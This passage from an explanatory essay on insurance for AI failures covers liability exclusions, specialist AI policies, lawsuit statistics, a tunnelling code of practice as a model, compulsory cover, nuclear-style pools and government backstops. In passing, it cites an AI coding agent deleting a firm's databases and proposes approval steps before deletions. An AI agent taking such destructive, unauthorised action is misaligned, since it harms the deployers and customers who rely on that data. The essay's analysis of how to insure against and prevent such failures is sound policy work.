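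The new exclusions would have made little difference to PocketOS, because standard American general liability policies already define tangible property to exclude electronic data. They matter more to someone injured by an AI product, because the firm responsible may have no cover. Other policies have gaps too. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, explains that cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and network security, while professional cover for technology firms protects companies that sell technology and probably not those that only use it. Honigman also warns customers that a seller's indemnity may have no insurance behind it. A small deployer's promise to pay under the illustrative clause may be uninsured too.

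### What specialist policies cover

A few specialist insurers now sell cover for AI failures, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Trout and colleagues report that the separate policies pay for problems such as false outputs, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. They describe the policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. Erin Kenneally, whose firm sells risk evidence to insurers, told Hinton in November that few companies have these policies (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

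Some sellers combine insurance with prevention. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. This arrangement is promising because a firm that pays for the bad actions it misses has a strong reason to get better at blocking them.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures in the developer's model, because these could hit every policyholder at once. This protects the insurer but takes away the cover a deployer needs most. In the earlier example, a fault in the model left a deployer owing its 50 customers $3 million, a full year's revenue. A $5 million policy would have saved it from bankruptcy, but with this exclusion the policy would have paid nothing.

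The exclusion is also hard to apply, because the insurer would have to establish whether the model or the deployer's software was at fault, a question the illustrative clause mostly avoids. Trout and colleagues concede that few claims will be large enough to justify investigating.

An insurer could instead cover model failures but limit the total it pays for any one flaw. If the limit were $50 million and all 1,000 companies in the example lost $1 million, each would receive $50,000. That is poor cover for a disaster, but if a flaw hit only 40 companies, the insurer could pay all their losses in full. The policy would have to define a single flaw carefully. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

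### How much have insurers paid?

There is very little public data on claims. Honigman repeats an unsourced figure that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses.

The most common statistics are lawsuit counts from Gallagher, an insurance broker. Insurance Journal reports that Gallagher found AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. These counts are poor evidence of how often agents delete databases. An insurer may never pay on a lawsuit, and a customer may make a claim without suing. A third of the cases were about patents, copyright, or personal injury, which here mainly means misuse of personal data.

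Another popular figure comes from a survey by the Geneva Association, a research body that insurers run. According to Trout and colleagues, the survey found that more than 90% of business leaders want insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Demand may be weaker than this suggests, because 10% isn't much. At that rate, a company that now spends $20,000 on insurance would pay another $2,000, a fifth of the average loss in the example above.

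### When tunnels were almost uninsurable

Tunnel insurers faced a similar problem around 2000. Fire and flooding had damaged Denmark's Storebælt tunnel, and a tunnel under construction at Heathrow had collapsed in 1994. *Modern tunnelling risk*, a 2017 article in Tunnels & Tunnelling, recalls fears that nobody would insure tunnels any more. Some insurers had already stopped. Others could charge more and cover less, but Tunnels & Tunnelling noted at the time that higher premiums might make tunnels too expensive to build. It also blamed insurers for offering broad cover without insisting on consistent precautions.

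The Association of British Insurers began discussing a joint code of practice in October 2001 and published it with the British Tunnelling Society in 2003. Some tunnellers were sceptical of the draft, but Tunnels & Tunnelling reported that the insurers refused to promise cover unless the industry managed its risks better. The code required each project to assess its risks at each stage, keep a register of them, and make somebody responsible for each one. Insurers could enforce this by suspending or cancelling the policy after a breach, according to Tunnelbuilder's *Code of Practice for Risk Management of Tunnel Works* (2003). An international version followed in 2006.

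ITA-AITES's *A code of practice for risk management in tunnel works* claims, in the introduction to its 2023 edition, that wide adoption of the code has reduced incidents and losses "to tolerable levels", but gives no figures. Cedric Wong, an underwriter at the insurer Swiss Re, said in 2017 that the code had made tunnels more insurable. He also said that low interest rates were drawing a lot of money into insurance, which would have made cover cheaper with or without the code. The evidence is therefore mostly the opinion of people who wrote the code or use it. Still, insurers did return to covering tunnels. For Crossrail, the railway under London, 28 of them shared a nine-year policy that gave them no right to cancel over bad claims, and the client agreed to bear a fairly large first part of each loss.

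AI insurers could copy much of this. A code for coding agents might require separate backups, narrow credentials, saved logs and an approval step before deletions. The insurer's engineers would check these safeguards, which a small customer can't do. It would help if insurers acted together, as the tunnel insurers did. Cyber insurers instead competed on price and were slow to demand basic security, and premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021 after ransomware losses surged.

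A deployer's breach should not cancel cover for harm to outsiders. If a deployer secretly switches off its approval step and the agent injures somebody, the victim needs the money just as much as if the deployer had left it on. The insurer should pay the victim and then recover the money from the deployer.

In construction, a contractors' all-risks policy generally covers everybody on the project, from the client to the subcontractors, so they can repair damage without first suing each other. A similar arrangement would suit AI, where one policy could cover the developer, the deployer and the customer. The firm that skipped its precaution should bear the deductible, so that each still has a reason to take care.

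Even an all-risks policy has exclusions. The owner and contractor of the Seattle tunnel claimed on the project's policy after their tunnelling machine stopped for two years. In 2022 the Washington Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the insurers, as Business Insurance's *Seattle tunnel machine breakdown not covered by insurance* (2022) reported. The policy insured the machine but excluded mechanical breakdown, which the judges held to include breakdown caused by faulty design. It didn't cover the delay either, because losing the use of the unfinished tunnel was not physical damage to it. An AI policy that excluded faults in the model and paid only for physical damage would leave its buyer with similar gaps in cover.

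### Should the law make AI firms buy insurance?

Compulsory insurance could give firms a reason to prevent harm that they are too poor to pay for. In the earlier example, a developer with only $500,000 wouldn't spend $6,000 on safety training. If the law made it insure the full $1 million, and the premium matched the risk, it would pay for the training because doing so would cut its premium by $10,000.

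Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for compulsory insurance and clear liability because insurers would act partly as regulators, gathering information about the risks and rewarding safer designs, though he doesn't claim they could replace regulation. That role depends on whether insurers can tell if a developer trained its model well. They could test the model, which is more than most courts could do, but a developer might still know about problems the tests miss.

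Trout and colleagues acknowledge that some insurers have protected clients from lawsuits by helping them hide damaging findings, so compulsory insurance would also need compulsory incident reporting. Firms also can't buy cover that nobody sells. If a law required $1 billion of insurance when the largest specialist policies stop at $50 million, it would in effect ban firms without reserves of their own.

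### Pools and the nuclear model

Developers could also insure each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by an insurer they jointly owned. Operators with good safety records paid less. Serious incidents then declined sharply, but the inspections and insurance were not the only cause, because government regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

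The usual model for larger disasters is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which divides the cost into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, and the nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion through charges collected after the accident. The industry is not liable beyond that, and the act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

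If AI had the same layers, they would divide the cost of a single flaw like this:

| Total harm | Insurers | AI developers together | Government, or victims if it doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |

The second row shows the shared flaw that hit 1,000 companies. The losses were too large for one insurer, but the layers cover them without public money.

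A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the American nuclear industry's pool. More than 90 reactors share the nuclear pool's $13 billion, which comes to about $140 million each. If five leading AI developers shared the same amount, each would owe $2.6 billion, and some might not have it. As in any shared fund, each would also have less reason to take care, because it would bear only a fifth of the harm it caused. But a pool of five can watch its members closely and charge careless ones more. Competitors may not want to show each other how they train their models, so the inspectors should probably work for the pool and keep what they learn confidential.

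### Would a government backstop make developers careless?

A developer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst disasters has less reason to prevent them, and may release a model it would otherwise hold back. Terrorism insurance provides some evidence for this. After 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped building projects until the American government stepped in. In 2002 the government set up a temporary backstop, which Congress has extended several times. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful.

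*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) replies that a government backstop already exists, because no government could credibly promise to abandon the victims of a huge disaster or let a vital industry collapse. Developers can therefore expect some help without paying for it. The paper proposes charging them a fee based on the risk they create. It argues that the fee would give them a clearer reason to be careful than Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near-disasters, because the smaller accidents that ought to trigger those damages may be hard to identify.

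The fee is the scheme's weak point, because a government agency would know much less than the developers about their models. The paper suggests surveying experts, including the developers' own, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. Any method of pricing a disaster that has never happened is hard to trust. If the true chance is one in 10,000 a year and the fee is based on one in 100,000, the developer pays for a tenth of the risk. That is still better than paying for none of it, provided that the scheme doesn't also encourage the developer to take more risk.

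Leaving the first layers with the industry helps here, because many precautions against a $100 billion disaster would also prevent a $1 billion one. A government can also attach conditions to its promise, such as security standards and outside testing. Trout and colleagues say that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. That profit is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no American nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer.
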